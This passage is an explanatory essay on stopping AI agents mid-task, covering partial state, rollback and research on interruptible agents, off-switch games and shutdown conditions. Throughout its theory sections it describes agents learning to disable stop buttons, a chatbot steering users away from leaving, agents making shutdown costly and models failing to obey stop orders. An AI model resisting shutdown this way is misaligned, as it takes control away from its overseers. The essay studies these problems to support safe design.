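# Interrupting AI agents mid-task: partial actions, rollback and safe stopping points

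## What is left behind when an agent is stopped partway

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result. Agents write software, book travel, pay invoices and run servers, and a single job may take hours. Sometimes a person has to stop the agent before it finishes because the request was wrong, the agent misread it or the money ran out. Any such stop, whether a pause, a cancellation or a kill, is an interruption. An interruption neither undoes the agent's actions nor completes the job. It leaves a partial state, with some steps done and others not, which can be worse than both the original state and the finished job.

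*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. The first three change only what the agent does next, but reversing an action means undoing its effects on the world, which is sometimes impossible.

### The agent loop, and where a task's state lies

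*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works through a task. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is one action taken through software, such as running a command or sending a request to a web service. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, so it may be stopped at any of hundreds of points.

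Even in a small task, what an agent leaves behind depends on when it is stopped. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. A limit of two rounds of tool use would stop it just before the edit, leaving the code unchanged. Stopping it after the edit but before the second test run would leave untested changes in the code.

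A half-finished task leaves traces in three places. The first is the agent's context, meaning the instructions, earlier messages and tool results that the model reads on each pass. The second is its workspace, the files and running processes on the machine where it works. The third is the outside world, where external effects include a payment, an email or a moved object.

These differ a great deal in how easily anyone can restore them. Context is only data, as Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out, so a program can always cut it back to an earlier point, whereas it can restore the world only in part. Deleting a newly created file undoes the creation exactly. Cancelling a booked ticket may cost a fee. A settled financial transaction may have no remedy. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model or planner cannot reduce these costs once the agent has acted, and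 that only different tools or a different order of steps can. (They present this as a proposition with a proof, though it follows more or less directly from how they define the classes of action. It seems right all the same.)

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the workspace from outside services because a runtime can copy and restore local files and processes, but a remote database belongs to someone else, and the agent can see and change it only through the operations the service offers. In the paper's example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the runtime restores only the workspace, the report disappears but the corrections remain in the database.

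According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, saves the conversation to disk as it goes and copies each file before editing it, so that the user can rewind both. It cannot rewind changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems. Anthropic warns that even inside the workspace, rewinding does not cover files changed by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts.

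Stopping an agent leaves little to undo if its task affects only its own workspace. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reset data-analysis agents and replay them many times on subsamples of a dataset to measure how far the agents pick analyses for their flattering results. This wouldn't work with an agent that charges credit cards, because resetting the agent doesn't reverse the charges. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a partially completed purchase as part of an agent's lasting state, along with its memories. Their survey of 435 works found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they recover from bad state, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

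### Pause, cancellation, kill, crash and shutdown

People use these words loosely. The practical difference between them is what survives.

A pause keeps the context and the workspace so that the agent can resume. Temporal's software runs long business processes as "workflows", and the company's *Workflow Pause* explains that pausing one prevents new work from starting but does not stop work already under way, which may still succeed, fail or time out. The pause does not stop the clock on deadlines either. The software does not show when the last running piece has ended, so an operator cannot tell from the pause alone whether all work has stopped. If the operator cancels a paused workflow, the cancellation takes effect only after somebody unpauses it.

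Cancellation is a request to stop that gives a process the chance to clean up first. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* compares it to SIGTERM, the signal used to request that a Unix program exit. A workflow that receives the request can release resources, undo earlier steps and notify other systems if a programmer has already written the code for it. A long-running task receives the cancellation only when it sends a "heartbeat", a periodic message that it is still running, so its effects can continue after the stop order. A task that never sends a heartbeat runs to its end. Some agent software lets the operator choose when cancellation takes effect. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes options to cancel immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. A delayed cancellation becomes immediate if it takes too long.

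A kill, which Temporal calls termination, ends the process immediately, so its code has no chance to clean up. Files on disk remain, as does any history kept by a separate system; Temporal records who requested the stop and why. Context held only in the program's memory is lost. Operators need this option because a process stuck on a bug may be unable to respond to a request to shut down cleanly.

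A crash does much the same damage as a deliberate kill, but its timing is unplanned and it may go unnoticed. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) notes that an agent's own list of what it has done is usually not durable, and that even a surviving list records only the model's account of what happened. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains that a saved conversation can contain a tool call with no settled result. Cloudflare's software repairs the record before calling the model again, so that the model does not silently repeat the action.

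Shutdown switches off the agent with no plan to restart it. The saved context and workspace may well survive, but no agent will return to use them, so people must handle any unfinished work. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's environment (the deployer, the platform provider or both) responsible for reverting the agent's effects where necessary, as well as halting it.

None of the five recalls an email. In a hypothetical example from the same blog, a user clicks "stop" and sees the word "stopped", but the agent has already sent two emails, put a meeting in the calendar and queued a chat message that may still go out. The model did stop generating text at once, but that is easier than undoing or cancelling those actions.

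Engineers of physical machines distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A fail-safe design responds to a fault by stopping, which suits machines that are harmless at rest. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train, and a train standing on protected track can usually wait. An airliner at cruising height cannot safely stop, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational. They keep working through a fault, typically because spare computers take over from the failed one. A software agent may need both kinds of design within one task, because stopping can be safe at one step and harmful at the next.

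### Moving a firm to a new billing provider

Consider a firm with 10,000 customers who each pay a monthly fee. A billing provider charges their cards automatically on the firm's behalf. The firm tells an agent to move it to a different provider, which takes five steps:

1. Open an account with the new provider.
2. Copy the 10,000 customer records into it.
3. Charge the first payment through the new account, which also starts that account's automatic monthly billing.
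4. Close the account with the old provider, which does not reopen closed accounts.
5. Email the customers about the change.

Suppose the due dates fall evenly over a 30-day month, so about 333 customers owe a fee each day. Suppose also that the old provider keeps charging until step 4.

| Stop after | What the stop leaves | Who is harmed | Does waiting make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | An empty new account; the old provider bills as usual | Nobody, apart from any fee the firm pays for the unused account | Barely |
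| Step 2 | Two copies of the customer records; the old provider bills as usual | Nobody yet, though a second company now holds the customers' details | Slowly: customers change cards or leave, and the copy goes out of date |
| Step 3 | Both providers bill the same customers | Customers, who pay twice; then the firm, which owes refunds | Yes, by about 333 customers a day |
| Step 4 | The new provider bills alone, and customers have heard nothing | Customers, who see an unfamiliar name on their card statements; the firm, when some of them dispute the charge | Yes, as each customer's due date arrives |
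| Step 5 | The finished move | Nobody | No |

The harm is greatest partway through the work, in the third row, where the agent has done more than half the job and every action has succeeded. If the work stays in that state for a week, about 2,300 customers pay twice. The order of the steps also determines who is harmed. If the agent had closed the old account before starting the new billing, a stop between the two steps would have left customers unbilled, and the firm would have lost income while its customers lost nothing.

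Here too, stopping the agent has different effects on the three places where state lies: the workspace, outside systems and the agent's context. Suppose somebody kills the agent after step 3. Its workspace may still hold an export file with the details of 10,000 people, while two accounts in outside systems are taking money. The plan that explained why there are two was in the agent's context. If nothing saved that context, the employee who investigates finds two live accounts and no record of which one the firm meant to keep.

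A stop during step 3 is harder still to handle. The agent has sent the charge request but has not yet read a reply, so the request is an in-flight call, meaning a tool call whose result is unknown. The request may never have reached the provider, the provider may have charged the card but the reply got lost, or the request may be in a queue and go through in a minute. The agent can't tell these cases apart because it sees only a call with no reply. If someone assumes the charge failed and tries again, the customer may be charged twice. Assuming it succeeded and closing the old account may leave the firm with no working billing, since the new schedule starts only after a successful first charge. Stopping the agent faster doesn't help, because the missing information is in the provider's records.

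### Going back, going forward and holding

There are three ways to deal with a partial state. The first is to go back, which here means refunding the payment, stopping the new billing, deleting the copied records and closing the new account. The refund is a compensating action, meaning a new action that makes up for an earlier one, so the original charge stays on the customer's statement. The second way is to go forward and finish the remaining steps. The third is to hold, which means staying in the partial state while preventing it from getting worse.

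Whether the firm should go back, go forward or hold depends on where the agent stopped. After step 1, going back takes almost no effort. After step 4, the old account cannot be recovered, so the firm can do little except go forward and send the emails. If the outcome of step 3 is unknown, going in either direction is risky, and the firm should probably hold until somebody has checked with the new provider.

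To hold after step 3, somebody has to suspend automatic billing at one of the two providers until the firm decides what it wants. Pausing the agent does not suspend the billing, because both billing schedules run on the providers' computers.

Choosing among the three responses also requires information that a stopped agent may no longer be able to give. The tianpan.co post proposes that a stop button should produce a list: what the agent did, what the stop interrupted, what is still in progress and what the user can undo. The user could then withdraw a calendar invitation, for example, but let an email stand. Such a list seems to describe a stop better than the single word "stopped", but it depends on software that keeps it and on people or programs able to act on it. A plain halt ends the agent's loop without performing any of the three responses, so after a halt at step 3, both providers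 still charge the next 333 customers the following day.

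## The assumption of a harmless halt in the theory of interruptible learners

The best-known mathematical work on interruptible agents addresses the danger that an agent that learns from experience may learn to keep people from stopping it, which is a different problem from double billing. Most of that work assumes that stopping an agent at any moment does no damage in itself. This harmless-halt assumption is rarely stated outright, but is implicit in technical choices, most of which have good reasons.

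Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 if it comes one step later and 0.25 if it comes two steps later. A policy's value in a given state is the expected discounted total reward from following the policy from there. A learner also has to explore, sometimes trying actions that look poor, to find out what they lead to.

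### Learning to act as if no interruption will come

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives nothing. Fetching a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the owner meant only to keep it dry. Another learner in the same position might discover that disabling the stop button yields even more reward.

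Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and leave the task itself unchanged. They describe it with three items, written (I, θ, π^INT):

- I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether to interrupt the agent after the history h of actions and observations. It might be 1 whenever an operator has pressed the button.
- θ is the probability that the agent obeys once the button is down. It changes over time.
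- π^INT is the interruption policy, the behaviour forced on the agent during the interruption.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that the interruptible agent takes action a after history h is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

When the button is up, I(h) is 0 and the agent follows π. When the button is down, the agent follows π^INT with probability θ and π otherwise.

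It may seem odd that a theory of stopping has an agent sometimes ignore the button. The reason is exploration: an agent that always stops in a certain state can never learn what lies beyond it. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies the theorems is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t counts the steps so far, and after a million steps it gives about 0.93. The agent would still ignore the button at about 7 per cent of steps, although holding the button down for another step or two would nearly always work. (The schedule is this slow because it has to cope with an operator who interrupts at every opportunity, so a real system could probably raise θ faster.)

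An agent is safely interruptible, in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, if it learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. More exactly, the definition covers any rule I for when to interrupt and any policy π^INT that the agent follows while interrupted. For each such pair, there must be some sequence θ, which scales the probability of interruption and rises to 1, for which the policy learned under interruptions becomes, in the long run, as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The comparison starts from the history the interrupted agent actually produced and assumes no further interruptions.

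A learner can fail this test in a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

Without interruptions, always choosing a earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 1.75 from the first state: 1 for the first step, at most 0.25 for the second (half a chance of earning 1, discounted by half) and at most 0.5 for everything after that. Always choosing b in the first state is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and keeps the agent out of the state where interruptions happen. A learner that accounts for interruptions when estimating future reward therefore prefers b. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the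 best policy for the uninterrupted task, and this gap never closes.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times an estimate for the next state. For the next state, Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action available there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes, even if an interruption forces that action.

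In the two-state example, Q-learning values the move into the second state as if the agent will choose a there, even if an interruption then forces b. Its estimates for the first state settle at 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so it keeps choosing a. Sarsa uses the value of the forced b instead, so its estimate for a in the first state falls as θ rises, and it ends up preferring b. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a small change, drawing the next action for its update from the agent's own policy and disregarding the forced one.

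Q-learning records that b earned 0 in the second state during the interruption, but this does not affect the choice in the first state, because only the best next action counts. Likewise, if a forced halt in the second state did harm worth 100, Q-learning would lower its estimate for halting there but not its estimate for entering that state.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the repair of Sarsa as a compensating reward, proportional to the value of the action the agent would have taken minus the value of the forced one. So the more damage a halt does, the larger the reward the learner receives.

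### How past and future damage drop out

The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This standard assumption is needed in the proofs because the learner has to try every action in every state repeatedly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "every mistake can be recovered from". That does not hold for an agent that has sent an email or closed an account that the provider will never reopen. Even where recovery is possible, it may be expensive, as with refunds to 2,300 customers. The theorems do not account for this expense because they concern only the agent's behaviour in the limit, which a finite loss along the way does not affect.

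Orseau and Armstrong also prove a wider result without this assumption. It concerns an idealised learner, one that no real computer could run, in any environment that follows deterministic, computable rules. Some mistakes in these environments are permanent, so no learner can be guaranteed to do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. The paper therefore uses a weaker benchmark, comparing the learner with the best possible agent starting from the history the learner has already reached. If a halt has left customers billed twice, the ideal agent also starts with those customers billed twice, so the comparison shows no shortfall. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal in this sense, because nothing it could do would help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that such a criterion gives an agent no incentive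 to avoid traps and even pushes it into them, since a trap might contain something valuable.

The interruption policy comes from outside the theory. Orseau and Armstrong give two examples, making the agent step away from a cliff and making it stop moving at once. For a robot carrying a heavy load, these could end very differently. The definition of safe interruptibility does not distinguish between them, because it must hold for *any* interruption policy, including one that makes the robot drop the load. This generality strengthens the theorem as a result about learning, since no choice of interruption policy can bias what the agent learns. It also means that a proof of safe interruptibility does not establish whether the halt is safe.

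The formula also replaces only the agent's next action, so it does nothing about effects already under way. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns of further problems with real stops: a program cut off from a tool may retry or find another route, and cutting the power can corrupt the logs.

### Two models in which being off costs little or nothing

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a small test environment for the stop-button problem. An agent crosses a grid warehouse, earning 50 for reaching the goal and losing 1 at every step. One cell on the direct path has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The agent can disable the freezing by taking a detour over a button. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the behaviour it follows, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not press it, but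 this required changing the code so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced rather than the one it had proposed.

In the story behind the grid, the freeze prevents collisions with other workers in a narrow corridor, but the grid contains no other workers. A frozen agent therefore can't block anyone or drop anything. It only fails to reach the goal and keeps losing 1 point of reward per step. The hidden score that Leike and colleagues use to judge safety matches the reward on uninterrupted episodes, so it isn't designed to measure damage from a halt either.

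In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that plans ahead and must decide whether to take an action without knowing U, the action's worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action, a rational human allows it when U is +10 and switches the robot off when U is −6, so proposing is worth 5 on average. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants gives it a reason not to disable its off switch.

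The paper assigns being off a value of zero "without loss of generality". That is fair in its setting because the human decides before the action begins and there is only one way to be off, so shifting the scale can set that outcome to zero. A task with several steps has a different halted state after each one, and no shift sets them all to zero. In the billing move, being off after step 1 does almost no harm, while being off after step 3 does more harm every day.

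The argument for deferring still holds after this change if the human knows what harm the partial state does, because she still picks the better option. The argument is weaker if she believes that stopping is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is fairly sure of its action and doubts the human's judgement may do better by acting without her. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They attribute the problem to the toddler's limited reasoning. They don't discuss where the car would stop, which might also matter with an adult passenger.

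Later versions of the game keep its basic structure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) again gives shutdown zero utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for less rational humans and leaves games with more than one round to future work.

### Carrying a load over a walkway

The problem with assuming a harmless halt is easiest to see in a numerical example. Suppose a robot carries loads across a factory hall. Taking a raised walkway has a penalty of 10, and going round has a penalty of 14. If somebody stops the robot on the walkway, the load falls and does harm with a penalty of 100. Let p be the probability of such a stop on any one crossing. The robot can also disable its stop button before crossing, which raises the penalty for taking the walkway to 12.

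| p | Walkway, button working | Walkway, button disabled | Going round | Choice of an indifferent learner | Choice of a learner that counts interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 12 | 14 | Walkway | Walkway |
| 3% | 13 | 12 | 14 | Walkway | Disable the button |
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 14 | Walkway | Disable the button |

An indifferent learner, such as Q-learning, acts as if it will never be stopped. It compares 10 for the walkway with 12 for disabling the button and 14 for going round, so it takes the walkway whatever p is. A learner that takes interruptions into account uses 10 + 100p for the walkway. When p exceeds 0.02, this is more than 12, so the learner disables the button. It never goes round, because that is always 2 more than disabling the button.

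The owner of the hall presumably wants the button to work, since the 12 in the table leaves out whatever the button was meant to prevent. If disabling the button is ruled out, the plan with the lowest cost is to use the walkway when p is below 0.04 and go round when it is higher. At 10 per cent, neither learner follows this plan. The indifferent learner accepts an average cost of 20 per trip to avoid a detour of 4. Because it is indifferent to being stopped, it has no motive to resist a stop, but it also has no motive to prepare for one.

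Armstrong and O'Rourke's account of "effective disbelief" explains why the two motives go together. An agent with effective disbelief in an event behaves as if the event could never happen, and would bet against it at any odds. They prove that, if the agent can't influence whether the event occurs, it behaves like an agent that receives one fixed reward whenever the event happens. A fixed reward for interruption is another form of the harmless-halt assumption, because it treats every halt the same, whether the load is resting on the floor or has landed on someone. An agent that effectively disbelieves in interruption has no reason to go round the walkway, because the detour is a precaution in case it is interrupted.

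Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same link in trained agents. They used a version of the off-switch grid and a second grid with a bottle of whisky in the agent's path. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the agent does better to avoid it. Q-learning and one variant of Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Another variant of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. The grids are tiny, but Langlois and Everitt also prove that each algorithm either takes changes to its actions into account or ignores them.

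They suggest a solution, in which the designer presents the whisky's effects to the learner as part of the environment while still presenting the off switch as a change to its actions. This separation is harder to make on the walkway, because the stop that the robot should not resist also drops the load.

### How far the interruption policy can make up for this

Orseau and Armstrong succeeded in removing a bias from learning. They also addressed the harm an interruption might do. In their account, the button is meant to lead the agent "into a safer situation", as stepping back from the cliff does. The interruption policy can depend on the whole history, so a designer can make it as careful as they like. If the robot's interruption policy is to finish crossing and set the load down, a stop above the walkway does no harm, and taking the walkway at a cost of 10 is right for every p.

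This defence seems correct, but it moves the problem to whoever writes the interruption policy, who has to work out in advance a safe response for every state in which a stop might come. For the billing move, that would include suspending one provider's billing after step 3. The robot also keeps moving for some seconds after the stop order, which is a drawback if the order was given because a person was on the walkway. An interruption policy can't run at all after the agent's process crashes or is killed.

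A designer can also restore the robot's motive to prepare by giving it a penalty of 100p for every crossing, whether or not the button works. The total penalty for the walkway is then 10 + 100p with the button working and 12 + 100p with it disabled, so the robot gains nothing by disabling it, and an indifferent learner goes round once p exceeds 0.04. But the designer has to know p and the size of the harm for every risky state before the robot starts work.

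Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this gap in their conclusion, which discusses scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop at 2am every night or a stop announced in advance. They write that the agent should not resist these interruptions but should also take measures to protect its current tasks, and that this "may require a completely different solution". To protect its tasks, an agent has to expect the interruption and take its effects into account, which their method works by preventing.

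Yudkowsky points out a related limit in *Interruptibility* (2017): the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it does not cover an agent that foresees one. An agent built on a language model may well foresee one, because its instructions may mention the nightly maintenance. The theorems then give no assurance about what the agent will do. It might tidy up before 2am or try to move the maintenance.

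### Later work on interruptible agents

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to several learners at once, starting from a case in which interruption is dangerous. Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. This makes braking dangerous and deters Adam from interrupting. A tamper-proof button would not have helped, because his controls still work.

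Their definition requires that interruptions still let agents explore, and that what an agent learns from a given state and action does not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can see every other agent's actions, but not if each sees only its own, because an agent then cannot tell a bad action from a good one spoiled by another agent's interruption. The remedy is to notify all agents when any of them is interrupted and drop those steps from the training data. Indifference to interruptions makes stopping safer here, since Bob's car no longer learns to crowd Adam's. However, dropping those steps also removes the data that would show what a halt had damaged.

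*Enter the Matrix* (2017) goes further and moves the interrupted learner into a simulation, where it keeps earning reward as if it were still acting on the world. The learner therefore has no loss of reward to avoid, but it also has no information about the partial state it left behind. If it were interrupted on the walkway, it would deliver its load in the simulation while the real load lay on the factory floor.

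Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can be made safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt's results bear on that question. Methods that simply maximise total reward take interruptions into account, as the evolution strategy did when it disabled the switch. Leike and colleagues class policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as unsafe without modification. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the reassuring result for Q-learning does not automatically apply to today's agents.

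More recent work looks more closely at what an interruption leaves behind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong on stopping agents, then adds that overseers need to track work the agent has delegated and have a safe way to resume if the stop proves unwarranted. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models on web tasks with persistent effects, while users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the changes they had already made with the user's new request. Changing an agent's instructions is milder than halting it, and these agents were still running and could in principle have fixed the problems. Other theorists have addressed halts by adding a condition of caution, which requires that stopping the agent do no harm.

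## Requiring that an agent can always be stopped without harm

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) calls an agent "shutdown instructable" if a person can reliably keep it in check. One of the three requirements for such an agent is caution, meaning that stopping it causes no harm.

Their model gives the human one chance to stop the agent. The agent makes some decisions, a human who has seen some of the results asks it to shut down or lets it carry on, and the agent responds. H = 0 means the human asks for a shutdown. S = 0 means the agent and any subagents it created have actually shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, where 0 is neutral. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or open a new window when she does.

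The three conditions apply to the agent's policy, and E stands for an expected value:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody issued the request, the agent would certainly shut down. The "do" means that the condition also covers requests this human would never actually make.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | k] < E[U_{S=0} | k], then H = 0, where k is what the human knows. She asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse to her than stopping, and may ask at other times too. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1, which rules out lying to her to avoid a shutdown.
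- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. U_{S=0} is what the outcome would be worth if the agent shut down, whether or not anybody asked. On average, that must be no worse than neutral.

Even getting agents to obey every stop order is hard. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and none of them always complied.

### An agent too costly to switch off

Without caution, an agent could meet the other two conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has arranged a firm's affairs so that the firm will end up 40 worse off than neutral if the agent carries on, and 50 worse off if it is shut down. A vigilant manager lets it carry on. The agent has told her no lies and would have stopped if she had asked, but the firm is still harmed. Caution rules out this arrangement because shutting the agent down would leave the firm worse off than neutral.

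An agent can become indispensable without scheming to. Midway through the billing move, for example, only the agent has a record of which account to close, so stopping it does more harm than letting it finish.

Together, the three conditions imply that the human does not lose, on average, by using the agent. If what she observes makes carrying on look worse than shutting down, she asks for a shutdown, the agent obeys, and she gets the value of a shutdown. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down, so she gets at least that value. Averaging over both cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. The caution condition requires E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

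Only the last step uses caution. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance alone are equivalent to "non-obstruction", which means that the human does at least as well as she would under a shutdown, even if her wishes change, as long as she stays vigilant. An agent that holds its user to ransom by making shutdown harmful can still meet this condition, because her outcome is compared with that harmful shutdown.

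### One average can hide a very bad moment

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility". *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) paraphrases the condition as "It is never harmful to shut down". The formula is weaker than either description because it takes a single average over everything that might happen.

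Suppose that a stop order is equally likely to arrive at any moment of the billing move, and that the firm values each halted state in dollars:

| When the stop comes | Share of the job | Value of being stopped then | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first charge | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| While both providers are billing | 1% | −50,000 | −500 |
| After the old account closes | 9% | +10,000 | +900 |

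The average is +400, so the agent counts as cautious, even though a stop at the wrong moment costs the firm $50,000.

In two footnotes, Carey and Everitt suggest ways to tighten the test. One is to treat each time step as a separate shutdown problem. The steps in which both providers are billing would then fail, with a value of −50,000. But the test for each step still uses an average. Suppose that in one run out of 100, the new provider's billing has silently failed by the time the old account closes, so a stop leaves the firm with no income and costs it $50,000. The other 99 runs are worth +10,000 each, so the average is +9,400 and the step passes.

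The other footnote assumes that U already reflects any aversion to risk. If the firm is averse enough to count the large loss double, the average in the table falls to −100 and the agent fails. So whether caution rules out one very bad moment depends on how heavily the human's utility function weighs that moment.

A stricter rule would require stopping to be harmless in every state the agent might reach. Gunter and colleagues suggest something close to this for their model, in which an agent should end up in one of a set of "safe states" that it cannot leave. The designer can count a shutdown as safe only if it does no harm. The agent could not carry out the five-step billing move under such a rule, because there is always a moment when both providers are billing. It would first have to change what happens if it is stopped at that moment.

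### Plans that contain their own ending

In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and builds tiny self-replicating machines to do it. If somebody presses a shutdown button, the AI takes no further action, but the machines may go on replicating. With an abort button, the partly executed plan and the abort together should leave the world almost as it was. The AI therefore has to build the machines so that an abort instruction, given at any time, makes all of them, including any copies, destroy themselves with hardly any further action from the AI.

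Automatic billing resembles those machines because it also carries on without the agent. To make the move abortable, the agent could suspend the old account one day at a time instead of closing it, and set the new billing schedule to lapse at the same hour unless the agent renews it. If the agent were stopped at any moment, the firm would be back with its old provider by the next day, and nobody would be charged twice. A copy of the customer records and some unfamiliar names on card statements would remain. The arrangement would also work if the agent crashed, whereas an abort that needs any action from the agent would not. It depends on both providers offering such settings, and somebody would still have to close the old account eventually.

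Stopping can conflict with leaving little trace, because refunding a payment or deleting copied records requires the agent to do more after the stop order. The user may not even want the agent to leave little trace. If the old account has already closed, deleting the new one would remove most signs of the agent's work but leave the firm unable to bill anybody.

Both aims are also hard to define. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* points out that an AI that values all outcomes equally has no reason to keep still. Its systems might keep running and do something coherent and harmful, so a shutdown goal has to specify harmless behaviour. The wiki article *Low impact* describes an agent that avoids large side effects in general, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice's broomsticks, which overfill the cauldron. Defining low impact as affecting as few things as possible is problematic because every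 act, even an internal decision, changes something.

Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. Ideally, they write, an agent would stop influencing the world when shut down and responsibly return control to the user. By that standard, an agent that has stopped but left its billing schedules running has not fully shut down.

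### Preparing for a stop without influencing it

The indifferent learners in the previous section have no incentive to build such an ending, because they act as if no stop will come. Causal indifference is meant to give an agent that incentive without giving it a reason to tamper with the button.

Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes an agent with two goals, Ua for its task and Ub for after a stop, and a button that somebody may press at a known time t. On rare occasions a hidden mechanism takes over the button. With a tiny probability it jams the button, and with the same tiny probability it pushes the button down by itself. The agent's utility counts only those occasions:

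U = q · [jammed] · Ua + (1 − q) · [pushed] · Ub

Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and q sets the balance between the goals. When the mechanism is in control, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent gains nothing by pressing or guarding it. But before time t the agent does not know which goal it will have to pursue, so it has to allow for both.

One result is that the agent puts off important decisions until after t. If a stop might come at 2am, an agent moving the firm's billing could copy the records before then and start charging customers afterwards. That is close to what Orseau and Armstrong wanted from an agent facing a scheduled interruption. (The agent would also try to acquire resources before t, which is less welcome.)

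How much the agent prepares for a stop depends on q. Suppose a precaution would prevent the $50,000 loss from a badly timed stop. If q is one half, the agent would pay up to $25,000 for the precaution, however rare stops were. If the real chance of a stop at that moment is 1 per cent, the precaution is worth only $500. Taylor mentions tying q to the actual probability of a button press, which would correct this.

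The content of the shutdown goal matters even more. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

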